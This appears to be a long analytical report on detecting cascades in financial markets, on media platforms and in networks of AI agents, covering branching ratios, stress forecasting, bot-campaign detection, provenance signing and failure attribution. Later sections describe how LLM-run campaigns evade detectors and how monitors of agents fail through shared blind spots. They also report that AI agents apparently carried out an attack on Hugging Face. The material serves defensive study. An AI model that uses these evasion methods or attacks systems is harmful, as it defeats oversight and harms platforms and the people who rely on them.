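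A high *n* also doesn't prove that traders are reacting to one another. Filimonov and Sornette note that a trader who splits a large order into pieces, as the mutual fund company's program did on 6 May, produces the same kind of clustering. The time stamps were accurate only to the second, but at the worst moment of the crash the price changed 194 times in one second. Filimonov and Sornette spread changes with the same time stamp randomly within the second. This seemed to cause little error in tests on simulated data, but it erases the sequence in which programs reacted.

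In 2013, Stephen Hardiman, Nicolas Bercot and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud disputed the long-term rise in *n*. Their model allowed earlier price changes to have much longer-lasting effects, and they found that *n* had been close to 1 since 1998. If they are right, *n* provides no evidence that automation made the market more self-exciting, though automation may have made the reactions faster.

The disagreement is easier to follow with a simpler estimate, the subject of Hardiman and Bouchaud's *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014). Over long enough windows, the number of events in a Hawkes model satisfies

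variance / average ≈ 1 / (1 − n)²

Independent events have a variance-to-mean ratio of 1, which makes *n* zero. If windows contain an average of 400 price changes, with a variance of 6,400, the ratio is 16 and *n* is 0.75. If longer windows give a ratio of 400, *n* is 0.95. Hardiman and Bouchaud reproduced Filimonov and Sornette's results this way, but concluded that any such measure must account for the time scale.

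Both short and long windows can distort *n*. Filimonov and Sornette acknowledge that short windows miss reactions to earlier events and so make *n* too low. Long windows include quiet lunch hours and busy periods after bad news, which make trading uneven even if no trade triggers another. The model also fits longer windows less well. Filimonov and Sornette's test rejected it in 0.1% of 10-minute windows, 13% of 30-minute windows and more than half of one-hour windows. Comparing *n* between two afternoons is therefore reasonable if it is measured the same way on both, but 1 − *n* is not a reliable measure of how close the market is to disaster.

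*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* applies the same kind of model to AI agents, with a similar threshold for runaway cascades, but leaves open how to estimate its parameters from real trading.

### Machine-learning forecasts of market stress

Most recent work uses programs to search many indicators for combinations that come before trouble. In a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) working paper, *Predicting financial market stress with machine learning*, Aldasoro, Hördahl and colleagues (2025) built separate stress indices for the American government bond, foreign exchange and short-term lending markets. The indices combine volatility, trading costs and price gaps that arbitrage would normally close. The researchers then used a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to forecast each index up to a year ahead from current stress and dozens of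 other indicators, such as flows into investment funds.

The researchers were mainly interested in bad outcomes, so they asked for forecasts such as the level that stress should stay below 90% of the time. The scoring rule for this level, *quantile loss*, gives a penalty of 0.9 to a forecast that is one point too low but only 0.1 to one that is a point too high. They scored each forecast on later months that were not in the model's training data.

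In forecasts of foreign-exchange stress three months ahead, the random forest's loss at the 90% level was 27% lower than that of a simple model that used only past stress. The random forest also did significantly better for short-term lending from two months ahead, but it never did significantly better for government bonds. An ordinary linear model with all 44 predictors fitted past data best but did worse than the simple model on new data, so a warning sign that fits past crises closely may have little value for predicting the next one. In forecasts of bond-market stress a year ahead, the linear model's loss was 18% higher than the simple model's.

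The 27% improvement measures how well the model estimates the upper range of stress, not how many more crises it predicted. The paper gives no count of correct and false alarms. The tests also contain few severe episodes. The data begin in 2003 and each forecast uses the previous seven years of data, so the tests must start around 2010, after the worst of the financial crisis. The only later episode in which all three indices spiked was the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020.

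The method forecasts monthly averages, which a crash lasting half an hour would barely change. The daily index for government bonds rose slightly around the flash event of October 2014, but that index records stress rather than forecasting it. The method is better suited to spotting fragile conditions months ahead, such as scarce funding or heavy risk-taking by investors, than to predicting a cascade between trading programs.

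*Predicting Financial Market Stress with Machine Learning* (Aldasoro, Hördahl and colleagues, 2025) explains its forecasts using Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the indicators that contributed to it. The version published by the Bank for International Settlements emphasises funding conditions, risk-taking and global financial conditions, while another version gives more prominence to economic expectations and uncertainty about monetary policy. Because the two versions differ, a regulator should be cautious about acting on one indicator just because a model ranked it highly. Even a stable ranking would only show which indicators help the forecast, and these may not cause the stress.

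A second BIS project forecasts gaps between the price of buying a currency directly and the price of buying it through a third currency. If a euro costs $1.10 and a dollar costs 145 yen, a euro bought through dollars costs 159.5 yen. If the direct price is 160 yen, the gap is half a yen, which traders would normally close within seconds. Aquilina, Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing artificial intelligence for monitoring financial markets*, trained a neural network on more than 100 daily indicators to predict the average size of such gaps. Its forecasts are for 60 days ahead, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. When the network raises an alert, a large language model searches the news, guided by the indicators the network weighted most heavily.

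In case studies, these searches found articles about the relevant problems days before turbulence. That could save a supervisor time, since an alert that includes a reason is easier to check than a number alone. But financial news always contains plausible worries, and these cases were chosen because turbulence followed, so they can't show how often a search would find an equally convincing story before a quiet week.

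Other studies have had mixed results. Slides by Gelos, a BIS economist and one of Aquilina's co-authors, cite a 2019 study in which machine learning did poorly at predicting banking crises. They also cite two studies from 2020 that found better results for financial crises more broadly. A Systemic Risk Centre article (2026) calls machine learning promising and says that traditional models often have high false-positive rates. A new model would need to cut that rate very sharply before most of its crash alarms were correct.

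### Recognising a crash under way

An alarm triggered by falling prices can't prevent the first losses, but it is based on much stronger evidence than an earlier warning would be. The E-mini's main trading session lasted 405 minutes. If a crash happened once in 1,000 trading days, an alarm that checked every minute and was wrong once in 10,000 minutes would still give about 40 false alarms for each crash. If each one paused trading for five seconds, as happened in 2010, the pauses would total less than three and a half minutes. By contrast, a rule that closed the market for the day whenever VPIN passed 0.53 would have done so on 26 days before 6 May 2010.

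Detecting a failure quickly does not help if nobody can stop or undo the harm. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* proves that, in its model, monitoring does not change the probability that an irreversible failure eventually occurs. The proof assumes that no review can stop the harmful action in time. Markets only partly fit this model because some trades can be reversed. Exchanges cancelled the worst trades of 6 May 2010 but let the sales of United's shares at $3 stand.

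## How can a cascade be detected on media platforms?

An exchange can detect a crash by watching a price, but a media platform has to answer three separate questions about an item: whether it will spread widely, whether the accounts spreading it are automated or acting together, and whether it is false. The answer to one is little help with the others. If several emergency services post the same flood warning in the same minute, the warning is coordinated and spreads fast, but it is true. The false Associated Press tweet of 2013 also spread fast, but it started as a single post from a genuine account, so a search for coordinated accounts would have found nothing at its source.

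### Will it spread?

Most posts get hardly any shares, so a program that always predicts that a post won't spread is nearly always right. Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, designed a test that avoids this problem. They collected 150,572 public photos uploaded to Facebook in June 2013, each with at least five reshares within 28 days. They gave a statistical model data on each photo's first five reshares and used it to predict whether the photo would reach ten. About half did, so guessing would be right about half the time.

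The same test works at any size, because on Facebook, roughly,

share of cascades of size k that reach size x = (k / x)^(α − 1)

with α close to 2. If α is exactly 2, half of the cascades that reach 5 reshares go on to 10, and half of those that reach 500 go on to 1,000.

The model was right 79.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 78.0% when it used only timing, such as how soon the fifth reshare came after the original post, but just 55.8% when it used only the photo and its caption. Accuracy was above 80% for photos from pages (the accounts of companies, brands and celebrities) and slightly below 70% for photos from individuals. Copies of the same photo often spread to very different extents, just as the same song's popularity varied across Music Lab's parallel worlds. But once each copy had a few reshares, the model could predict fairly well which would spread furthest.

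The weak result for content may be out of date, since the image software of the time could do little more than recognise food, landmarks and similar categories. The sample also left out photos deleted within the 28 days, which may have included some of the most harmful.

It is much harder to predict success before anyone has shared an item. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict the size of cascades on Twitter from facts known in advance, including how well the author's earlier posts had done. They scored each model by

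R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average size)

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Even their best model scored below 0.5. In simulations, small mistakes in judging an item's appeal were enough to keep the score well below 1, so more data may not help much.

Martin and colleagues call the approach of Cheng and colleagues "peeking" because the model sees part of the outcome before it predicts the rest. This is a fair objection to any claim to know why things spread, but it matters less to a moderator deciding which of a thousand posts to check first.

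Large cascades are rare, as market crashes are, so most alarms about them would be false. Only 2% of the photos posted by individuals reached 100 reshares. If an alarm caught 80% of those and wrongly flagged 20% of the rest, fewer than 8% of the photos it flagged would reach 100 reshares.

### Are the accounts acting together?

Researchers usually look for coordination by drawing a network. Each account is a point, and a line joins two accounts that post the same text, link or picture within a few seconds or minutes of each other. If two accounts do this more often than chance would explain, they may be working together.

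Unconnected accounts can share the same story within seconds of each other by chance. Suppose 1,000 such accounts all share a story at random moments over ten hours. Any two of them have about a 1 in 1,800 chance of posting within ten seconds of each other, so about 280 of the 499,500 possible pairs will do so. If the same accounts share 20 such stories, about 29 pairs will coincide on exactly two. The expected number that coincide on three or more is only 0.1, so three coincidences suggest that two accounts are connected. This evidence is much weaker if everyone shares each story within an hour, as can happen with breaking news, because about 90 pairs will then coincide on three or more by chance.

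Forwards on the messaging app Telegram cluster soon after the original post. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected more than a million messages from 195 public channels, many of them about the wars in Gaza and Iran in 2025. Half of the channels' forwards came within about two hours of the original post, and a tenth within about two minutes.

Busy accounts also coincide more often than quiet ones. Antonakaki and Ioannidis therefore divided the number of matching posts, *c*, by a measure of how much the two channels post:

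strength of link = c / √(n₁ × n₂)

Two news channels with 400 posts each and 20 matches get a score of 0.05, while two campaign channels with 40 posts each and 12 matches get 0.3. Without this correction for channel size, large ordinary channels ranked above the campaigns.

Even a strong link does not prove manipulation. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that similar patterns can emerge without any intention to coordinate. For example, fans who all post a band's new single at midnight would look much like a botnet.

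### What happens when an LLM rewrites every post?

Researchers seldom know which real accounts belong to a campaign, so they can't easily measure how many a detector misses. Antonakaki and Ioannidis created their own campaigns, in which an LLM wrote posts for 5 to 20 invented channels, and added these to the real Telegram data. Each channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover and up to four that pushed a fictional claim.

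The table shows how well each detector ranked campaign channels as more suspicious than ordinary ones. The score is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen campaign channel above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the detector compares | Score against an easy campaign | Score after a change of tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 1.00 (copied posts) | 0.36–0.53 (reworded posts) |
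| Time of posting | 0.95–0.97 (within five minutes) | 0.42–0.54 (spread over six hours) |
| Similar words | 0.86–0.93 (distinctive invented names) | 0.74–0.80 (vague claims) |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 (four campaign posts a day) | 0.87–0.94 (one vague post a day) |

A detector that looked for shared links worked perfectly until the campaign stopped using links. An operator with an LLM can easily reword posts, spread them out and leave out links. The detector that compares meaning is less affected by these changes because it uses a language model to represent each post as a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings have similar numbers. It could even match an English post with a Russian version of the same claim.

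The detector scored 0.87 to 0.94 against quiet campaigns, but most of the channels it flagged would still be ordinary ones, because these heavily outnumbered campaign channels. When each campaign channel restated the claim in its own style, an average of only 0.3 of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. A threshold low enough to catch eight of the ten campaign channels also flagged 16.6% of the ordinary ones, or about 32 if all 195 were active. Four out of five flagged channels would then be false positives. Most of the wrongly flagged channels relay the same news agencies or repeat one another. The detector flagged 29% of channels that collect open-source intelligence, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels.

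The campaigns were synthetic, and their channels had only two weeks of history. Real operators may be harder to spot if they use older accounts, or easier if they make careless mistakes. Other work suggests that evasion is becoming more common. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites studies in which coordinated accounts varied their posting intervals and imitated the language of genuine communities.

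Checking individual posts for AI-written text is not enough to identify a campaign. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) cites research in which people recognised AI-written text only 50% to 52% of the time, and describes automated detection as unreliable for short posts. Many genuine users also have an LLM write or edit their posts, so even a perfect detector of AI text would not identify a campaign.

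Published accuracy figures for bot detectors may also be too high. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that standard tests often compare bots with randomly chosen users, who mostly post much less. A fairer test would compare bots with people who post as often, and would try the detector on later events and other platforms.

Campaigns may also become harder to distinguish from ordinary posts as LLMs write more of those posts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested this by simulating 100 Telegram channels with LLM agents. By the detector's measure, the simulated channels resembled one another about 40 times as much as real ones did. Among these channels, the detector scored only about 0.6 even on the loud campaigns, which it had identified perfectly in real data. The simulation probably exaggerates the problem, because all the agents used one model and read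 the same news.

### Is it false?

Waiting for a second source prevented the headline crashes in Wang and Saxena's simulation, but a second source adds little unless it is independent of the first. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 reports of some kind are true, and an outlet publishes 80% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. It will publish 80 true reports and 90 false ones, so a report it carries has a 47% chance of being true. If a second outlet with the same record checks each of these independently, it will publish 64 of the true ones and 9 of the false ones, so a report in both has an 88% chance of being true. If the second outlet copies the first instead, the chance stays at 47%, no matter how many other outlets also copy it.

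A program that counts outlets has to work out who copied whom. Identical wording, a shared mistake or a link to an earlier article can reveal copying. Telegram makes part of this easy, because a forwarded message keeps a record of its original channel and time. A reworded post carries no such record. In the simulation by Antonakaki and Ioannidis, ordinary channels almost never forwarded campaign posts. But in each of two runs with a reworded campaign, 15 of them restated its made-up claim in new posts, which a program that counted channels would have treated as 15 separate sources.

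*Signed provenance* is a way to check whether an item came from its supposed source. The publisher's software computes a short code from the file, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters the file. It adds a statement of who made the file and when, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. C2PA is an industry standard for attaching such records to pictures, videos and other files.

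A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed this exact file, but not that the content is true or that the right person was using the key. The hijacked Associated Press account had the correct name and a genuine history, so a label identifying the source would have made the false tweet more convincing. Signing would have helped only if the agency had kept its key separate from its Twitter account, because an account that signed every post automatically would have signed the hackers' tweet too. Signing would have been more clearly useful for the old United Airlines article, because a signed publication date would have shown that the story was six years old.

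A missing signature is weak evidence that a post is fake as long as most genuine posts are also unsigned. Screenshots don't carry the original's signature, and platforms often remove signatures when they process uploads. If a publisher signed everything it released, a missing signature would be more informative, and a trading program could ignore unsigned stories attributed to that publisher.

### Testing a recommender from outside

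Outside researchers can use controlled accounts, sometimes called *sock puppets*, to investigate whether a recommender is helping an item spread, which none of the methods above shows. They might create 40 accounts with the same age, location and type of phone, then have half watch every video about a rumour to the end and half skip such videos. If the rumour later fills 30% of the feeds in the first group and 5% in the second, watching the videos probably caused the recommender to show more of them. Each group needs several accounts because even identical accounts can receive different feeds, and researchers who compared only two accounts could mistake that variation for an effect.

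Controlled accounts could also have recorded when the false name from Southport entered TikTok's search suggestions, if someone had been checking every few minutes. But these accounts show what a recommender offers to artificial users, not how many real people saw it. A program that watches every video on one subject may behave unlike any human.

In November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, issued preliminary findings that TikTok's recommender risks exposing children and vulnerable users to harmful content, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate".

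### What the Digital Services Act gives researchers

The Commission made those findings under the Digital Services Act, whose strictest rules apply to services that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month, or about 45 million people. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the companies that run these services must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services and algorithms, including harm to elections, civic discourse and public security. They must also commission independent audits and offer a recommender that does not profile the user. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, which it classed as a search engine, to the list of services under these rules.

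Platform companies make the first assessment of their own risks, as Katrin Weller noted in a lecture summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Article 40 of the Act gives researchers a way to check. Article 40(12), in force since 2023, lets them ask a platform for publicly visible data, including in real time where technically possible. Article 40(4) lets them apply through a national regulator for non-public data, which could include records of what a recommender showed. That route opened fully in October 2025. *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a 2026 note by the law firm Matheson, reports that the Irish regulator had not yet used its power to demand such data. This matters because most of the large platforms have their EU base in Ireland.

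Public data has also been hard to obtain. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that the Commission found X had accepted only 4.7% of requests. Under the decision, according to *Digital Services Act* on the German site netzpolitik.org, a wait of more than two months counts as undue delay, and eligible researchers can collect public posts automatically without X's permission. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International free access for research ahead of the Hungarian elections. The group had lost an earlier case over German elections because it waited too long to sue.

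In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to give researchers free access to data within six months, followed by an outside audit. An advisory board of national regulators had called the original plan "overall inadequate" (Pala, 2026, *EU Commission accepts X action plan to address bloc's digital rules breaches*). *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) reports that X had not granted direct access to any researcher whose application was tracked by one project. The Commission has also preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta gave researchers inadequate access to public data.

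In a preliminary finding of December 2026, the Commission accused Meta of failing to properly assess the risk of scam advertisements, including those that use AI to impersonate public figures, and of failing to tackle fake accounts that post them in bulk. According to *Meta faces fines* (2026), the Commission wants Meta to share signals about suspicious content with banks and other trusted organisations. Meta can still contest the finding.

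### Which warnings could reach traders in time?

Futures began to fall about two minutes after the false Associated Press tweet. A program could check an article's date, verify a signature or search for an older copy within that time. In the United Airlines case, it would have had 33 hours. Early sharing can also be measured within minutes, but it shows only that many people are about to see a story. A trader who knows this may sell before they do, even if she doubts the story, and so add to the cascade.

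Networks of coordinated accounts take longer to detect because the evidence comes from repeated coincidences in their activity. A firm could compile a list of suspicious accounts over several weeks and check it instantly when a story appears. The list might help against a botnet, but it would not include a hijacked news account.

Data obtained under Article 40 will usually arrive long after the market has moved. Even live access would not help a trading firm directly, because the law requires researchers to be independent of commercial interests. A firm can instead buy comparable access to X's public posts. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that this access cost at least $5,000 a month.

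Corroboration is the most useful check for a sudden report, but it is hard to apply in the first two minutes. True news often starts with one source too, so the lack of a second is only weak evidence that a report is false until other reporters have had time to look.

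## How can failures be detected in networks of AI agents?

A firm can monitor what its own agents do with a report, even if it can't verify the report within two minutes. Suppose a company announces a quarterly profit of $120 million at 9:00:00. At 9:00:05, a news-summary agent drops a zero and writes $12 million. At 9:00:40, a research agent compares this figure with the $115 million that analysts expected and recommends selling. At 9:01:00, a trading agent sells 10,000 shares.

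Testing the agents separately would probably not have prevented the sale. A summary agent that gets one figure in 1,000 wrong would do very well in its own test, and the research agent would draw sensible conclusions from the accurate summaries testers gave it. Emergent failures are even harder to find this way, because they can happen without any agent making a mistake. In the simulation by Wang and Saxena, selling on a report of accounting fraud was a defensible decision for one agent, and it crashed the market only when hundreds made it at once. Darius and colleagues point out that a system can produce bad results even when every component behaves well, and that effects on the whole system need to be assessed by looking at the whole system. But testing every combination of agents soon becomes impractical. Twenty agents can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and the agents in each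 group can act in different orders.

### Which records a monitor needs

To reconstruct the sale, a monitor needs to know which agent sent each message and to whom, which source and model each decision relied on, and what action followed. The messages connect the trade to the summary. The source shows that the company actually announced $120 million, and the model's name helps identify other agents that might make the same error. The record of actions separates errors that cost money from those that no agent acted on.

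Many logs keep only what each agent wrote, so a reader who sees "$12 million" can't tell whether the summary agent dropped a zero or copied a misprint. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how such gaps affect the diagnosis of failures in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, using a small program that recorded everything each agent received, wrote and did with its tools. They then asked an LLM agent to find the agent and the step (one action by one agent) responsible for each failure. With complete records, it named the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Without the agents' inputs, the figures fell to 56% and 19%. Removing the description of the system as well lowered them to 54% and 17%.

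In these tests the LLM also had the correct answer to the task, which someone investigating a real failure may not have. Each system had a single developer, who could record everything. If the research agent belongs to one firm and the trading agent to another, no one may have the records of both.

### Tracing an error to its source

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines an error as *decisive* if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the paper attributes the failure to the earliest. In the example, that is the dropped zero, although stopping the trading agent would also have prevented the loss.

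Chen and colleagues instead blame a later agent for missing the mistake if that agent had the job of catching such mistakes. Under this rule, the research agent would be at fault if it was supposed to compare every figure with the original announcement. Both rules are reasonable, but they can lead to different answers for the same log, so accuracy scores based on different rules are not directly comparable.

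Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 agent systems that were trying to answer practical questions, often by searching the web. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, or nearly half an hour per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The researchers then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find the agent and the step responsible for each failure. It named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once, compared with about 21% for random guessing. It was best at finding the right step when it read the log one step at a time, but it succeeded in only 14.2% of cases, compared with about 12% for random guessing. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy at finding the right step fell to nearly zero.

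Later methods do better because they follow the error through the log. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts where the failure becomes visible and works back through the outputs that led to it. An LLM marks where an error enters, passes through, changes or gets corrected, and looks for loops in which agents repeat an action that isn't working. It then chooses, from at most four candidates, the step whose correction would most plausibly have prevented the failure. In the example, the method would work back from the sale to the recommendation and then to the summary, and should recognise that the research agent only passed the error on.

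The table compares results on the same 184 failures, 58 from one carefully hand-built system and 126 from systems that a program had assembled.

| Method | Hand-built: right agent | Hand-built: right step | Generated: right agent | Generated: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12% | 4% | 29% | 19% |
| GPT-4o reading the whole log | 48% | 5% | 60% | 16% |
| Following the error's path | 74% | 33% | 67% | 50% |

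This is a large improvement on GPT-4o alone but a small one on the best earlier method. On the hand-built system, the new method found the right step in about two more logs out of 58 than the earlier one did. *ASCon* (2026) reports higher figures for a specially trained model, 82% for finding the right agent and 64% for the right step, but on a different set of failures.

In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 60% of the hand-built system's failures but the right step in only 7%, which suggests that it often blamed the right agent for the wrong reason. The verdicts are more useful when combined across many failures. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods correctly identified which agent in the hand-built system caused the most failures. A firm with a hundred failed runs could therefore learn which agent to fix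 first, even if it couldn't trust the verdict on any single run.

These methods give no warning, because the search starts only after somebody has noticed a failure. In the example, it might begin hours after the sale, when someone asks why the firm sold at a loss. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company took until 20 July 2026 to find that its own agents had probably carried out the attack of 11 to 13 July on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. All 184 logs used in the tests came from runs that ended in failure, so the tests also don't show how often the methods would find a fault in a run that had succeeded.

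### Looking for unusual agents

A faster approach is to represent the network as a graph, with a point for each agent and an arrow for each message, and look for anything unusual while the agents are working. *G-Safeguard* (2025) describes a detector that estimates, after every round of messages, how likely it is that an attacker is influencing each agent. *SentinelAgent* (2025) also examines the links between agents and whole paths through the network, because checks on one agent's input and output can miss a failure that involves several agents. For example, a summary agent that normally writes to one research agent might be suspicious if it suddenly wrote to forty.

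The dropped zero would not produce such a pattern, because the wrong figure followed the usual route from summary to research to trading. A detector would have to check the content of the messages. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that represents the meaning of each agent's messages as numbers, averages them across the network and flags the agents farthest from the average. It was tested on networks of four shapes, in which attackers had tampered with some agents' instructions, tools or memories. When one attacked agent and one normal agent were chosen at random, the detector ranked the attacked one as more suspicious between 87% and nearly 100% of the time. In one test, agents arranged in a chain answered common-sense questions. After three rounds, 43% of them were giving wrong or malicious answers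 without the detector, compared with 22% when the agents it flagged were cut off.

The method assumes that most agents are sound. Suppose ten agents summarise the same announcement, and one writes $12 million while the others write $120 million. The average is $109.2 million, which is $97.2 million from the wrong figure and $10.8 million from the correct one. But if seven agents have adopted the wrong figure, the average drops to $44.4 million, which is $32.4 million from the wrong figure and $75.6 million from the correct one. A detector that flags the three most unusual agents will then flag the three that are right. The same can happen with real messages, which contain more than one number. The check therefore works best in the first seconds, before the error has spread. If the firm has only one summary agent, as in the original example, there are no other summaries to compare.

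Pan and colleagues always flagged three agents. In a network with no attacker, that rule would cut off three healthy ones, so their results do not give a false-alarm rate for ordinary use. Cutting off the wrong agents can do harm. In another of their tests on a chain, attackers planted false memories, and 21% of agents misbehaved after three rounds with no defence. More often than not, an older detector ranked attacked agents as less suspicious than normal ones. With that detector, the share of misbehaving agents rose to 41%, presumably because it removed agents that were giving correct answers.

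Honest mistakes may also be harder to detect than attacks. Pan and colleagues' detector gave high scores to manipulative phrases such as "should be accepted as accurate", but a summary that mistakenly says "profit was $12 million" contains no such phrase.

### Do the agents act as a group?

Trading agents can affect one another through a price without exchanging messages, in which case a graph of messages would show no connection between them. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) presents tests that need only a record of what each agent did. The tests check for information that is present in the group's actions taken together but not in any single member's actions.

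Suppose two agents each buy or sell at random, and the price rises a minute later if they made the same choice and falls if they didn't. Knowing what one agent did is no help in predicting the price, but knowing what both did predicts it perfectly. The pair carries one bit of information, enough to settle one yes-or-no question, and neither agent carries any of it alone. One of Riedl's tests calculates

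score = I(V now; V next) − sum over agents of I(X now; V next)

Here V is a measure of the whole group, X is one agent's action, and I is the *mutual information*, the number of bits that one quantity provides about the other. A positive score means that the group's present state provides more information about its future than the sum of what its members provide separately.

Riedl applied the tests to a guessing game. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each chose a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all reacted the same way, the total kept swinging past the target, so they had to respond differently from one another. The game resembles a market in that the agents affected one another only through a public result.

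In 600 groups, Riedl compared the score above with scores for the same data shuffled to remove any real coordination. About 3.5% of groups passed the usual test of statistical significance, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. However, the combined results of all the groups gave overwhelming evidence of coordination. The effect therefore seems real but too weak for this test to detect reliably in a single group, and a firm usually has only one network to monitor.

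Coordination is not necessarily a fault either. In Riedl's game, groups did better when their members both shared information and complemented one another. Telling the agents to think about what others might do made the group's behaviour more predictable, but success rates did not differ significantly between versions of the instructions.

Herding can even make the score negative. Suppose ten agents always act alike, and their shared action fully predicts whether the group's next result is high or low. The group's behaviour then gives one bit of information about that result, but so does each agent's behaviour alone, so the score is 1 − 10 = −9. Riedl notes that such duplication can hide genuine coordination. A monitor looking for high scores would therefore miss a crowd of identical sellers. The test would also have found nothing in the example, because it needs many rounds of behaviour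 and the wrong figure passed through only once. The results so far come from one game and mostly concern pairs of agents, so they can't show how well the method would work on a trading network.

### Planting harmless errors

A firm can also plant an error to learn in advance how far a real one would spread. It could give the summary agent an announcement from an invented company, change the profit figure in the summary, and see which other agents repeat the false figure or act on it. The test should run on a copy of the network that cannot place real orders. It also needs comparison runs with the correct figure, because agents sometimes make mistakes or recommend selling without any planted error.

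The results can be used to estimate the reproduction number, R = *k* × *p*. Suppose five research agents read each summary (*k* = 5), and an average of 40% of them repeat the planted figure across 50 trials (*p* = 0.4). If each agent that repeats the figure passes its report to another five agents that behave the same way, R is 5 × 0.4 = 2, and the error would probably keep spreading.

Even if an agent repeats none of 50 planted errors, its true probability of repeating one could be nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 20 similar readers, R could then be as high as 20 × 0.058 = 1.16, so the error might still spread. The firm would need about 60 trials with no repeated errors to put the upper limit on R below 1, and more for a safety margin.

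*From Spark to Fire* showed that planted errors can spread far through a network of agents, and the network's layout may affect how far they spread. When Pan and colleagues attacked undefended agents answering common-sense questions, 33% of agents were misbehaving after three rounds in a tree-shaped network, compared with 47% in a star, where one agent connects all the others. But on a set of mathematics problems the two layouts differed by little more than one percentage point, so a firm would have to test its own network with its own tasks.

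The choice of error also affects the result. A test based on famous hoaxes could make a network look safer than it is, because a model may recognise them, as Gemini did with the Associated Press tweet. In the example, a dropped zero in an invented company's accounts would be a better test. It might show, weeks before the real error, that the research agent never checks a summary against its source, but it would not detect the real error when it happened.

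### When the monitor has the same blind spot

The simplest monitor for the example is a second LLM that checks the summary against the announcement. This should catch careless errors. But if the summary agent got the figure wrong because it misread an unusual table, a monitor built on the same model might misread the table the same way and approve the summary.

Adding more monitors of the same kind helps only up to a point. Suppose a shared flaw makes all of them miss 5% of errors, and each one independently misses 30% of the rest. With *n* monitors, the share of errors that all of them miss is

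0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3ⁿ

This is 33.5% with one monitor, 7.6% with three and almost exactly 5% with ten. Adding more monitors cannot bring it below 5%.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, by two Federal Reserve researchers, derives a result of this kind, which it calls a "non-diversifiable detection floor". It models safeguards as a controller that observes the system only partially, through a set of monitors. The floor mirrors the monograph's result for losses, which assumes that all the agents depend on one model. The monograph's stronger claim about irreversible failures also assumes "commit-exogeneity", which in effect means that the monitor does not alter how often irreversible actions occur. That assumption would not hold for a firm that delays each order until a check is complete. The monograph does not estimate how high the floor would be for any real set of monitors.

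Some evidence suggests that a monitor can share a model with the agents it watches without performing worse. All the agents in the generated systems that Zhang and colleagues studied ran on GPT-4o. When Liao and colleagues tested four models as judges of logs from those systems, GPT-4o did best, finding the faulty step in 50% of cases, while the others each found it in about 40%. But the judges were told that each run had failed, which made their task easier than noticing a failure unprompted. GPT-4o was also the judging method's default model, so the instructions may have suited it better.

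It is sensible to use a different model for the monitor, though errors are often correlated even between models from different companies. A monitor that doesn't use an LLM may be more independent. For example, a short program could compare each profit figure with the previous quarter's and hold any report that shows a drop of more than half. It would catch the $12 million figure if the previous quarter's profit was similar to this quarter's actual profit, but it would also delay some accurate reports of bad results.

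The monograph also describes a tension between using diverse monitors and protecting against compromised ones. If nine monitors share a model and a tenth uses a different one, ignoring whichever monitor disagrees with the rest protects the firm against a hijacked monitor, but it could also mean ignoring the only one that detects the error.

### When every agent is right about a wrong input

Suppose the summary agent copied the figure correctly, but the announcement was a forgery, like the Emulex press release. No agent has made a mistake or come under an attacker's control. Wang and Saxena classify this as an attack on the source of information, separate from attacks on the agents.

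Most of the methods described here would miss the false $12 million figure. Ten summary agents would all report it, so none would look unusual. An attribution method that always names one agent as the source of a failure would still name one of them, because the logs used to test it always contain an agent at fault. Planting errors beforehand could have shown how far a false figure would spread, but not that the $12 million figure was false.

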